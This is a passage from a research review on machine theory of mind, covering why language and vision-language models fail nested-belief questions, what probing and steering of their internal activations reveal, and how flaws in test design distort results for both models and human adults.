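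Adding video to the text also lowered both models' scores, while it helped people. If the only problem were extracting facts from the video, a model could have ignored it and relied on the written description. Li, Liu and colleagues also found that internal signals in two of the video models distinguished correct from incorrect beliefs, which suggests that some wrong answers do not come from missing information.

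### Stories that require no viewpoint

This explanation is least able to account for the text-only scores on second-order questions. The best score was 50.9%, compared with 96.3% for people, and no model had to interpret an image. Newer models also do poorly on second-order questions in purely written tests, including Claude Opus 4.7 on Chen and colleagues' stories and GPT-6 Sol on You and colleagues' stories. Both answered first-order questions so well that they must usually have worked out what each person saw or heard.

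This explanation does predict some drop in accuracy from first-order to second-order questions about pictures. To say where Ben thinks Ann thinks the key is, a viewer has to judge both what Ann could see and whether Ben could see her watching. GPT-4o judged visibility correctly 87.5% of the time with the Lego figures. A model with that accuracy would get two independent judgements right about 77% of the time, a drop of 11 points. In the written stories, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped 41 points and GPT-6 Sol dropped 30. Misjudged viewpoints can make second-order questions harder in images and video, but most of the drop must have another cause.

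## Fourth explanation: models hold the belief but answer from something else

A model that answers "shelf" when asked where Ann thinks the key is may never have worked out her belief, or it may have worked it out and then answered from the key's true location. GridToM raised the second possibility because signals inside two models separated right beliefs from wrong ones even though the models answered poorly. On this view, a model correctly infers belief from perception, and the error arises when it turns the encoded belief into an answer.

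If this view holds, the model should contain the right belief when it answers wrongly, and a small internal change should correct the answer without adding anything to the story.

### How researchers look for a belief inside a model

A language model passes a text through a stack of layers. At each word, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier words.

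In probing, researchers record a model's activations on many stories and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict from those activations whether, for example, a statement matches Ann's belief. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain that information, though the model might not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations to answer a question. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple example. In one text a linguist sees a student, and in another an actor does. The model has to say who saw the student. Researchers run the model on the actor text but replace the activations at one word and layer with those from the linguist text. If the model now answers "linguist", the inserted activations carried the information that led to that answer.

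Activations carry many kinds of information at once, so researchers often search for a small part of them, called a subspace, and swap only that part between the activations for two texts. They can also steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, usually in a direction that a probe has learned. Swapping and steering show that a change to the activations can alter the answer, but they don't by themselves show that the model produces its answers that way without the intervention.

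### Correct beliefs behind wrong answers

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) probed Mistral-7B with stories such as one about Noor, a barista. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each version came with a statement about what the pitcher contains. A probe had to use the activations of a single attention head to predict whether the statement was true, or whether Noor would think it true.

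Linear probes could decode the truth from many heads. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Whether "almond milk" matches her belief depends on the combination of what she saw and what the pitcher contains. A linear probe only adds up weighted evidence, so if the model represented these two facts only separately, the probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, which is short of 80%. The model itself must therefore have combined them to some extent.

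Yet Mistral answered only 33% of two-option false-belief questions correctly, as this explanation predicts. Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-7B. The scores are percentages, and random guessing would get both versions of a story right 25% of the time.

| Model and direction of the push | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
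| Mistral, no push | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, statement true for the character | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, statement false in reality | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, true for the character and false in reality | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, no push | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, true for the character and false in reality | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Strengthening the signal for the character's belief did not help Mistral. Weakening the signal for reality did, and the combined push helped most. Mistral seems to encode the belief, but the signal for reality seems to override it. DeepSeek's results are less encouraging, because the push helped when the character had missed the change and hurt when she had seen it. The share of stories in which DeepSeek got both versions right barely changed, so the push mainly made it more likely to treat characters as mistaken.

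The signals are also fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes follow-up work on several model families, in which representations of other people's beliefs improved with model size and instruction tuning but still shifted with irrelevant changes in wording. Representations of what was actually true were fairly stable.

Li, Liu and colleagues used similar steering on two video models, giving them GridToM's animations and descriptions together. They selected the attention heads that best separated right from wrong statements and pushed those heads towards the main character's perspective. The table shows the percentage of story pairs for which each model answered both versions correctly.

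| Model | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | First-order | 0.8 | 22.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Second-order | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | First-order | 23.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | Second-order | 15.4 | 24.2 |

Guessing would score 25%, so three of the four scores were still no better than chance after steering. LLaVA had scored near zero because it gave the same answer to both versions of almost every story. Any change that made its answers vary more could have raised its score towards 25%. Steering towards the view of an all-seeing observer helped less, which is some evidence that the direction of steering mattered.

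The one score above chance, for getting both versions of a pair right, is inconsistent with the scores for each version. After steering, Qwen2-VL reportedly got 60.4% of the true-belief versions and 97.4% of the false-belief versions right. It must then have got both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, which is more than the reported score, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. The probes are also hard to interpret, because their labels combined whether the input showed the character's own perspective with whether the stated belief was correct. A probe on an attention head could score well partly by detecting the perspective.

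### How a model looks up what a character saw

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how models produce correct answers. It studies instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B on stories about two people who each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see the other, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

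While reading, the model labels each person, container and drink by order of appearance, such as "second person" or "second drink". It stores the labels for Carla and the cup alongside "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find the label of the matching drink, then uses that label to fetch "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

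A patching experiment shows that the model represents a label for the answer before it represents the word itself. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the activations at the final position, just before the answer, from this story into the original one. When they copied them from one of the last layers, Llama-3-70B answered "tea", the second story's answer. When they copied them from an earlier layer, between 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to both stories but the first drink in the original. The copied activations evidently contained the label "first drink", which the model used to retrieve "beer" from the original story.

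Some stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". A further lookback brings information about Carla into the question about Bob. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on stories in which Bob could not see Carla, but replaced its activations for the visibility sentence with those from stories in which he could. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink Carla had poured. The researchers could not establish exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

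The model stores the parts of a belief as it reads and assembles them through lookbacks only when the question arrives. This complicates the idea that a model holds a belief and then loses it, because a wrong answer could come from a failed lookback, in which case the model never formed the complete belief. The experiments cannot show how often this happens, because each used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. The questions were also first-order, and the text was explicit about who could see whom.

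### One place for the value, another for whose view counts

Steele and colleagues asked what distinguishes a belief from a fact inside a model. Their texts were as short as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Given a few worked examples, three base models (Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B) usually answered "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked the cup's actual color.

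The researchers first compared two texts, one in which Anna believes the cup is blue and one in which she believes it is red. They found a small subspace that changed the answer about Anna from "blue" to "red" when they copied it from the second text into the first. This subspace is the value slot, where the model keeps the colour it is about to report.

If the slot specifically stored beliefs, changing it should not affect answers about reality. To test this, Steele and colleagues located the slot using only questions about what Anna thinks, then swapped it while asking for the true colour. The swap was almost as effective on these questions. They report that transfer between belief and reality was 89–95% of the slot's full effect, though their results table gives 87% for OLMo-2. So the slot holds "blue" without marking it as Anna's belief or as the truth.

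The distinction appears instead at the end of the question, in a separate subspace that they call a router. To find it, they took a small part of the model's activations on a text about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour, such as a green hat, and copied it into a question about the cup that the model would otherwise have answered with the true colour. The answer changed every time to "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be. If the copied part had contained a colour, the answer should have been "green", so it had switched the question from reality to belief without carrying a colour. A corresponding router for reality switched questions the other way, and each router had little effect when used to make the opposite switch.

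Models seem to rely on these routers in ordinary use. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2, with no other change, cut correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero. Removing the reality router cut correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%, while removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference. However, one check failed in the Qwen models, where copying the belief router into a question that already asked about a belief sometimes disrupted the answer. This suggests that the copied activations were slightly unnatural there.

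The text may state the belief that fills the slot, or the model may have to infer it, as when Anna paints a cup blue, Ben repaints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Changing whom Carol saw changed the answer about her belief at least 98% of the time in Qwen and Mistral. In the base models, a subspace found using stated beliefs kept most of its effect on inferred ones. Steele and colleagues did not locate the step that fills the slot with an inferred belief, but they propose that it is a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues found.

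This mechanism makes the fourth explanation more specific. When a prompt named no perspective, as in "The cup is", the models reported reality in at least 75% of cases. If a prompt about Ann fails to engage the belief router, the model should likewise report reality and answer "shelf", even if it has all the information it needs about Ann.

### Nested beliefs may need a router of their own

In an appendix, Steele and colleagues extended the experiments to second-order beliefs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a slot located with first-order questions had 90% of its full effect on second-order answers, and one located with second-order questions fully controlled first-order answers. Second-order beliefs therefore seem to use the same slot as first-order beliefs.

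Models do not seem to use the same router for questions about a person's belief and questions about a nested belief. The evidence comes from the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, tested on texts about deception in which the truth, the person's belief and the nested belief were three different colours. The router for each kind of belief had no effect on questions about the other.

This explanation would account for both wrong answers in the key story. The correct router would select "drawer". The router for Ann's own belief would select "box", a shallower-belief error, and the router for reality would select "shelf". Weak inhibition of the truth explains only "shelf". The finding by You et al. that many wrong answers are based on evidence for a shallower belief fits this account, but it would also fit a model that had never worked out the nested belief.

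Steele and colleagues call the appendix preliminary, and its two results come from different models with different prompts. The evidence for a shared slot probably comes from their standard second-order sentences, which a model can get right while ignoring Anna. If the model did ignore her, the two slots would match for a trivial reason. The evidence for a separate router avoids this problem but comes from a single model.

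Another result in their favour is ambiguous in the same way. Base models that nearly always failed the second-order sentences got 99% or 100% right when a prompt led them through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. Steele and colleagues conclude that the models had the ability and needed a cue, though the first step, Ben's belief, already produces the right colour.

Some support for separate routers comes from outside theory of mind. The companion paper *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports the same arrangement of slot and router for paintings, memories and hypothetical situations. For example, a flower might be red in reality but purple in a portrait. Combining two contexts, such as a painting of a photograph, produced a new router. If nested beliefs work the same way, their difficulty may have little to do with minds, and models should also struggle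 to keep track of pictures within pictures.

### Three questions about one character

*CARD* is the most direct test of whether models use what they encode. It gave four vision-language models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Gemma-4-E4B, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B and InternVL2.5-8B) still frames from a game in which a traveller has to pass through two gates. Two other characters hold the gates open with levers, and each should let go only after seeing the traveller cross. Characters can see up to five squares away. *CARD* varied whether the traveller crossed and whether the crossing point was in view, and asked the models three yes-or-no questions.

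The table gives the correct answers for a lever-holder. Brackets show where the models' usual answer was different.

| Situation | "Belief": did the lever-holder see the crossing? | "Knowledge": can it tell whether the traveller crossed? | "Intention": should it release the lever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed, in view | Yes | Yes | Yes (no) |
| Crossed, out of view | No (yes) | No | No |
| Did not cross, in view | No | Yes (mixed) | No |
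| Did not cross, out of view | No | No | No |

Answers about belief followed what had actually happened. When the traveller crossed out of the first lever-holder's view, all four models answered every time that the lever-holder had seen it. For the second lever-holder, Qwen2-VL and Gemma were right about half the time. Answers about knowledge more closely followed what the character could see. When the first lever-holder couldn't see the crossing, Qwen2-VL and Gemma answered the knowledge question correctly every time and InternVL did so 89% of the time, while LLaVA was at chance.

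Answers about intention followed a fixed expectation that the lever-holders would keep holding the lever whatever happened. *CARD* also describes a fixed expectation that the traveller would go ahead, but the detailed scores do not quite fit this. They imply that Gemma told the traveller to go when the gate was open and to wait when it was shut, and the other models also nearly always said to wait at a shut gate. None of the models took account of whether the traveller could see the gate.

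The "belief" questions ask whether someone saw an event, which tests perception inference, so the failures on them are failures to say who saw what. These results count against the claim that vision-language models are good at perception and struggle only with belief. They also support a version of the fourth explanation, because most of the models took the limits of the character's view into account when answering about knowledge but ignored them when answering about sight.

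The intention scores show how a model can look competent without considering anyone's mind. Always answering "keep holding" is right in three of the four situations, so the models would score highly for intention on a test made up mostly of those three. However, *CARD*'s questions are about what a character should do next, whereas most intention questions are about why someone acted, so a model could recognise people's goals in pictures and still fail on *CARD*. *CoSToM* (2026) gives a separate reason for doubt about intention, because it found that intentions were harder to decode from models' activations than beliefs or desires in dialogues about negotiation and persuasion.

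*CARD* then tested whether the internal signal for belief affects decisions about action. Probes could read the signal with 78% to 94% accuracy. Pushing it strongly one way and then the other changed 15% to 41% of answers about the first lever-holder's belief and 29% to 40% of answers about its knowledge, but at most 6% of answers about intention. Removing the signal did not affect the intention answers. None of twelve prompts reliably fixed them, although one stated the rule for when to release the lever. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gave the lever-holder the same fixed advice.

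*CARD* concludes that the models encode belief but do not pass it on to the part of the computation that chooses an action. The steering results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because for the first lever-holder, pushing the models' own signal for *intention* did not change any answers about intention. The answers may have been too firmly fixed for any of these pushes to affect them, in which case the belief signal's failure to change answers shows little about belief in particular.

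*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports a similar split in a treasure-hunting game, where vision-language models' stated beliefs did not match their movements. It attributes the mismatch to the models confusing whose frame of reference applied when they moved. This is a problem with viewpoint taking, so a gap between belief and action can have a spatial cause.

### When a readable state is not a belief

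The main objection to this explanation is that researchers can often read or manipulate a state that the model does not use as a belief. In Steele and colleagues' results, the swaps showed that the slot controlling the answer did not distinguish a colour word in the clause about Anna's belief from one in the clause about reality. Yet a probe could tell the two apart with perfect accuracy from the activations at the colour word. The probe result alone might have suggested that the model labels each colour and uses that label to answer.

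Steering has the opposite weakness, because a strong push can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and its answer then reveals little about how it normally works. Subspace searches carry the same risk, since a flexible enough search may find some part of the activations that can be made to control the answer. Steele and colleagues therefore limited their search to simple linear subspaces. Their removal experiment is the best reply to this objection, because they took something away from an ordinary run and the model lost the corresponding ability.

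The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose stricter standards. They require a belief-like state to be accurate, coherent with other such states, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Steele and colleagues cite them but do not claim that their own routers qualify. The evidence on these standards is mixed. Zhu and colleagues' best heads were fairly accurate, but sensitivity to irrelevant wording counts against uniformity. Models clearly use the routers when they report a stated belief about a colour, but *CARD* found no sign that models use what they encode when choosing an action.

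A defender can reply that the fourth explanation requires only that the right information be present in the model when it answers wrongly, which is much less than a belief in the philosophers' sense. For first-order beliefs, Mistral meets that condition reasonably well, because some of its heads tracked Noor's belief while its answers followed the truth. Steering also corrected many of its wrong answers without spoiling most of the others.

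The evidence is much weaker for second-order beliefs. Steele and colleagues used prompts that already produced correct answers, so they showed how a model can succeed at a nested question but not what happens when it fails. GridToM steered failing models, but their scores stayed below chance. None of these experiments took a model that had answered "box" and checked whether "drawer" could still be decoded from its internal state.

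## Fifth explanation: the ranking comes from how the tests are built

This explanation attributes the ranking to the test questions, whereas the first four attribute it to a fault in the models. Suppose a respondent skims the key story and gives the most obvious answer every time. Asked why Ben moved the key, it correctly answers that he wanted to hide it from Ann, because people who move something as soon as someone leaves are often hiding it. Asked where Ann thinks the key is, it wrongly answers "on the shelf", because that is where the key is. The respondent looks good at inferring intentions and bad at inferring beliefs, although it hasn't considered anyone's mind in either case.

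Psychologists deliberately make the character's belief false, because otherwise a child who reported the truth would pass. Intention questions often lack this safeguard, since the right answer is usually what most people would want in that situation. If this difference produces the ranking, intention questions with unusual answers should be hard for models, and belief questions with obvious answers should be easy.

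### Right intentions from wrong evidence

*How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?* (Wen, Mainali and Sen, 2025) tested four models on 30 photographs of people. The models had to state what each person intended or felt, which visual cues showed it, and what might happen next. Smaller models sometimes named the right intention while misreading the picture. A seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model didn't recognise firefighters and police officers from their uniforms but inferred their intentions correctly. GPT-4o-mini mistook a purse for a camera and still got the overall intention right.

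These examples show that such guessing happens, but the scores don't suggest that it is common. DeepSeek scored 17 out of 30 for intentions and 16.5 for cues, and GPT-4 scored 27 for both. The marking even favoured intentions, because Wen and colleagues deducted half a point for mistakes about objects when marking cues but ignored those mistakes when marking intentions. The totals don't show whether a model's right intentions and right cues came from the same photographs. The study has no separate score for beliefs, so it can't show that intentions are easier to guess than beliefs.

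All four models failed on a photograph of someone cheating in an exam, describing the person as focused or multitasking. DeepSeek described a scene of bullying as an amusing interaction. These descriptions fit what people in such poses are usually doing but miss the detail that makes each scene unusual.

Some tests covered earlier also include intention questions with an unusual answer, and models did badly on them. In *CARD*, the models advised the lever-holder to keep holding even in the one situation where letting go was correct. In Chen and colleagues' cookie story, most models explained the father's choice with a sensible motive that was not his. That story also requires viewpoint taking, so the error may have started with that step.

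A pair of stories would better show whether a model is guessing. In one, Ben moves the key to the box after Ann leaves, as before. In the other, Ann has asked him to put it there, out of a visiting child's reach. "To hide it from Ann" is right for the first story and wrong for the second, and a model would get credit only if it answered both correctly. Some belief tests already pair true-belief and false-belief versions of a story in this way.

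### Belief questions can be guessed too

A respondent who always reports reality will fail a false-belief question, but one who has learned that the answer is usually the old location can pass. Critics raised this problem soon after models began to pass the tests.

Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of newly written false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds solve. In one classic version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes small changes that Tomer Ullman made to such stories in 2023, such as making the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original but failed to recognise that the character in the new version knew what was in the bag. Natalie Shapira and others found that models passed some theory of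 mind tests and failed others, and argued that some successes came from shortcuts.

Those models are long out of date, but GPT-4o showed the same bias on GridToM's first-order questions with video and text. It nearly always treated the character as mistaken, so it would have scored perfectly on a test with only the false-belief versions.

A bias can also make a model look worse than it is. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compares GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on several tests. On the faux pas test, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact, LLaMA2 beat people and GPT-4 did poorly. The researchers then varied how likely it was that the speaker did not know the fact. LLaMA2's lead was illusory and may have come from a bias toward attributing ignorance. GPT-4 seemed able to make the inference but was too cautious to commit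 to a conclusion.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) controls for these biases. In each of its 12 scenarios, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, with the first character either present or absent. The passages also vary which location is mentioned first and which last. Half of the 192 passages involve a true belief and half a false one, so always choosing the object's original location scores 50%, as does always choosing its current one. The researchers measured which of the two locations had the higher probability as a model's next word.

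The study tested 41 open-weight models, and 14 responded reliably to whether the character had been present. The models' average accuracy was 56.4% and the best scored 74.5%, while people scored 82.7%. Larger models did better, gaining about eight points for each tenfold increase in size. So some models do more than repeat a familiar answer, even when neither bias helps. But the study left out closed frontier models, and its main sample stopped at 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how well today's best models would do.

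Trott and colleagues also found that the wording of a question can hint at the answer. Some passages ended with "John thinks the book is in the", and others with "John looks for the book in the". With "thinks", both people and models chose the old location more often, whether or not John had seen the book being moved. The researchers suggest that "thinks" weakly implies that the person is wrong. Most belief questions in tests of models use this verb, so their wording may push a model towards the correct answer when the belief is false.

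A respondent who always reports reality can also get many answers right on some tests that include true beliefs. In Hi-ToM, the object's real location is the right answer to half of the first-order questions, according to You and colleagues' audit. At second order, two-thirds of the right answers match either the real location or the answer to the shorter question. Hi-ToM's design therefore makes nested beliefs look easier than they are, whereas this explanation requires a design that makes them look harder.

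### What success on such tests can show

Researchers disagree about what a right answer is evidence of. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that part of the disagreement is over whether a model has to match only people's behaviour or also the computations behind it. A model that answers "to hide it from Ann" meets the first standard, but it meets the second only if it got there by considering what Ben wanted and what he expected Ann to think. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model meets the second standard, but a test that varies the story can rule out some of the simpler ways of reaching the answer.

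Another approach is to use games instead of stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play two games against computer programs. A player has no familiar story to recognise and has to act on predictions about an opponent.

In the first game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does well by working when the employer is about to inspect and shirking otherwise. A program played the employer, and its choices were based partly on what the employee was likely to expect, so a good player had to consider how their own choices would change the employer's. GPT-5's average payoff of 26.6 was statistically indistinguishable from people's. GPT-4.1 (18.5), DeepSeek (18.0) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (14.2) did worse than people.

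The second game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. People did slightly worse against the more sophisticated programs, while GPT-5 did slightly better. If nested beliefs were a fixed obstacle for models, GPT-5 should have struggled most against the deepest reasoner.

But high payoffs don't always require an accurate view of the opponent. In the first game, Sohail and colleagues also prompted models to predict the employer's choice before each move. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were less accurate than chance. DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1, and its predictions were no better than chance. Without the prompt, DeepSeek had shirked in almost every round, which an employer can easily learn to exploit. Much of its gain probably came from becoming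 less predictable.

GPT-5 had its own advantage, because it reasons at length before answering. It may also have found regularities in the programs' moves without attributing beliefs to them. The games therefore don't invalidate the low second-order scores under direct prompting, but they show that story questions can miss abilities that matter in an interaction.

### Adults on deeply nested beliefs

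Test design could mislead researchers about people as well as models. Psychologists have argued for almost thirty years about how many layers of belief adults can follow, and much of that argument is about the test questions.

In a 1998 study, Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall read short stories about social situations to adults, then asked what the characters thought and wanted. *Does reading words help you to read minds?* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) reports that accuracy fell from 85% at four layers to below 50% at five. Scores on factual questions of similar length stayed above 90%. *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Valle, Massaro and colleagues, 2015) used the same kind of test and found that adolescents and young adults did worse at three to five layers than at one or two.

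O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) argued in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* that many of the questions were faulty. Of the 50 questions about mental states they examined, 13 could be split into separate statements with fewer layers. One of these, supposedly about four layers, was that Simon imagined that Betty wanted to marry Edward but that Edward wanted to marry Susan, whom Jim would have liked to marry. No part of it has more than two layers. Seven other questions had no answer in the story.

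O'Grady and colleagues wrote new stories and filmed them. Participants chose between two continuations that differed in a single mental state, such as whether Stephen knows or doesn't know what Elaine knows. Adults succeeded at up to seven layers. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in writing and added a stricter version, in which people saw only one continuation and judged whether it fitted the story. People were 85% accurate in the original format and 81% accurate in the stricter one, and they were above chance at every depth in both.

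Jones and colleagues gave the same material to GPT-3, which did about as well as people on questions with up to four layers of mental states and then faltered. It was nearly perfect on questions with seven layers of something else, such as possession, so long chains of embedded phrases were not the problem in themselves. But possession chains are easier in that the owners don't hold conflicting views of the same fact.

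### Blocking the partial solutions

Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, doubted that adults could follow so many layers. They calculated how many different beliefs a fully recursive reasoner might have to consider. With A people, L possible locations and R layers, the number is

A·L × (A·L − L)^(R − 1)

The key story has three people and three locations, which gives 9 possibilities at one layer, 54 at two and 11,664 at five. Few people could work through thousands of possibilities while reading a short story, so Wilson and colleagues looked for an easier way to reach the right answers.

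They found one in the true-or-false format. The statement "Ben thinks Ann thinks the key is on the shelf" is false if Ben thinks Ann thinks it is in the drawer. Someone who works out only what Ann thinks (the box), or only what Ben thinks (also the box), will also call the statement false and be marked correct. In one published question with nine layers, 14 of the 16 ways of following only part of the chain gave the correct answer. Similar problems affected more than half of the questions in two major studies, one of them by O'Grady and colleagues.

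In their own stories, the characters' views differ more often. In one, two children, their parents and their grandmother each see a different part of a drawing's journey from a box to a bedroom. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is. Participants could still see the story as they chose from seven answers, so guessing would score 14%. Most partial solutions led to one of the wrong answers.

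| Five-layer questions | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Older stories | 80 |
| New stories | 17 |
| New stories, second group of people | 15 |
| New stories, with a large bonus and help | 45 |

The help consisted of a practice story and a series of questions that added one layer at a time. Blocking partial solutions explains only part of the drop from 80% to 17%, because the new stories also contain more changes to track, and one is much longer. Some partial solutions also still work on the new questions. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the older tests overstated how deeply adults reason. A 2025 commentary, *What makes social abilities sophisticated?*, likewise calls the evidence for highly nested reasoning in people weak.

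### Do adult-level scores for models survive this criticism?

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with adults on MoToMQA, a test with seven stories and 140 true-or-false statements, half about mental states and half about facts. The table counts layers in the usual way, which gives a number one lower than the test's own count. Scores are the percentage of statements judged correctly, and guessing would score 50%.

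| Layers | Adults | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 93 | 95 | 95 |
| 3 | 82 | 73 | 79 |
| 4 | 98 | 82 | 77 |
| 5 | 82 | 93 | 71 |

Adults did better at four layers than at three, and GPT-4 did better at five than at three. This pattern is easier to explain if some of the deeper statements have shortcuts that let respondents answer without following every layer. Street and colleagues suggest instead that adults may switch to a different way of thinking at four layers, and that GPT-4 may have learned the human pattern from its training data.

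The statements probably allow partial solutions, because they have the format that Wilson and colleagues criticised. Street and colleagues included equal numbers of true and false statements at each depth, which catches a respondent who calls every complicated statement false, but not one who ignores a character whose view matches someone else's.

The human scores also need care, because Street and colleagues counted the adults as right on a statement whenever a majority of the roughly 200 people who judged it were right. If every adult had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right nearly every time. The table therefore shows how many statements most adults got right, which is a higher standard for a model than a typical adult's accuracy. It also hides any gradual decline in individual accuracy as layers are added.

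Street, Siy and colleagues have themselves become more cautious. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, they concluded that the best models had "developed a generalised capacity for ToM". In the abstract of the 2026 version, they suggest only that large models' linguistic abilities may support more complex inferences, and they note in the discussion that the results may not carry over to more natural situations.

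### The same stories with one more layer

The main objection to this explanation is that it can't account for a drop in scores from first-order to second-order questions about the same stories. You et al. found such a drop, of 29 points. Both sets of questions were open-ended and scored the same way, so answer options and the odds of guessing can't have caused it.

A first-order question has one especially tempting wrong answer, the real location. A second-order question also has the answers to shallower questions, and a defender of this explanation might argue that this extra trap makes it harder. But a respondent who followed both layers of belief would avoid both traps, so the extra trap reveals a failure to follow the layers rather than causing it. The models also missed many of the control questions, which had fewer traps of this kind.

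The human results support the same conclusion, though less firmly. When Wilson and colleagues gave people a bonus and help, most answered correctly about both new stories at one and two layers, and only at greater depths did correct answers fall below a majority. Adults can therefore manage a second layer even in stories written to block partial solutions. However, they had just answered the one-layer question, while the models under direct prompting had not.

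Test design still affects how large the second-order drop looks. Whole-story scoring magnifies the drop. True-or-false statements that allow shortcuts may hide most of it, which could be why GPT-4's score fell only from 100% to 95% on MoToMQA.

The reply also leaves out intention, which this explanation accounts for better than the others do. Models scored higher on goals than on beliefs in Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test, and the order reversed when Chen and colleagues asked for open answers.

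## What changes when one step is done for the model

A model that wrongly answers "box" in the key story may have relied on the wrong event, or it may have worked out "drawer" and then reported something else. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, but they can learn more by doing one step for the model and checking whether the errors stop. The table shows what to expect if each explanation alone accounted for all the errors.

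| Explanation | Model sees only what the character perceived | Model gets a correct record of who knew what about whom | Model reasons at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models do not derive beliefs from perceptions | First-order errors stop | Errors continue if the model must still draw the inference | Large gain if it writes the inference out |
| Each layer needs its own evidence | First-order errors stop, many second-order errors continue | Second-order errors mostly stop | Gain, because it can look for each layer's event |
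| Models fail to take another's viewpoint | Gain with images, none with written stories | Gain with images, none with written stories | Little gain if it has misread the scene |
| Models hold the belief but answer from something else | Gain, because the competing answer is gone | Little gain, because it already has the information | Gain if writing the belief down brings it into the answer |
| The ranking comes from the tests | Gain only if the deleted text held a tempting wrong answer | Little gain on flawed questions | Little gain on flawed questions |

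The experiments below mostly use written stories, so they provide little evidence about viewpoint taking. However, writing down a person's position first did help with Zhou and Kong's videos.

### Deleting what a character missed

Jung and colleagues designed PercepToM in 2024 to do the step from perception to belief for the model. The model first lists who perceived what each sentence of a story describes. A simple string match then deletes every sentence whose list lacks the character's name, and the model answers from the remaining sentences. In the key story, Ann's version keeps the sentences about the drawer and the box but drops Carl's visit, so it ends with the key where she thinks it is.

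These are the scores, in percent, on ToMi stories in which a character has missed something:

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | PercepToM | PercepToM with correct lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0 | 93.0 | 100 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 98.7 | 91.5 | 99.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.7 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 98.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 80.3 | 90.0 | 74.4 | 98.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7 | 63.0 | 96.4 | 97.0 |

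PercepToM raised the average from 67% to 91%, but just telling the models to think step by step raised it to 87%. For GPT-4o and Llama-3, step-by-step prompting worked better than PercepToM. The supposedly easy step of listing who perceived what limited these two models, since replacing their own lists with correct ones raised both to 98% or more.

The improvement is consistent with several rows of the table. Deleting Carl's visit leaves the model with one less inference to make, but it also removes the answer "shelf" from the text, which would help a model that had inferred Ann's belief but then reported the truth instead.

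Even with correct lists, GPT-4o correctly answered only 66% of the questions about stories in which nobody missed anything. It scored 100% with SymbolicToM, an earlier method that also gives the model only what the character knows. SymbolicToM rewords "Where will Bob look for the celery?" as "Where is the celery?", and Jung and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference. If they are right, asking about a person was enough to cause errors, even when the text contained only what that person knew.

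PercepToM filters the story for one character, and Jung and colleagues did not report scores for first-order and second-order questions separately. Their results therefore cannot show whether filtering helps with nested beliefs.

### Building one person's view inside another's

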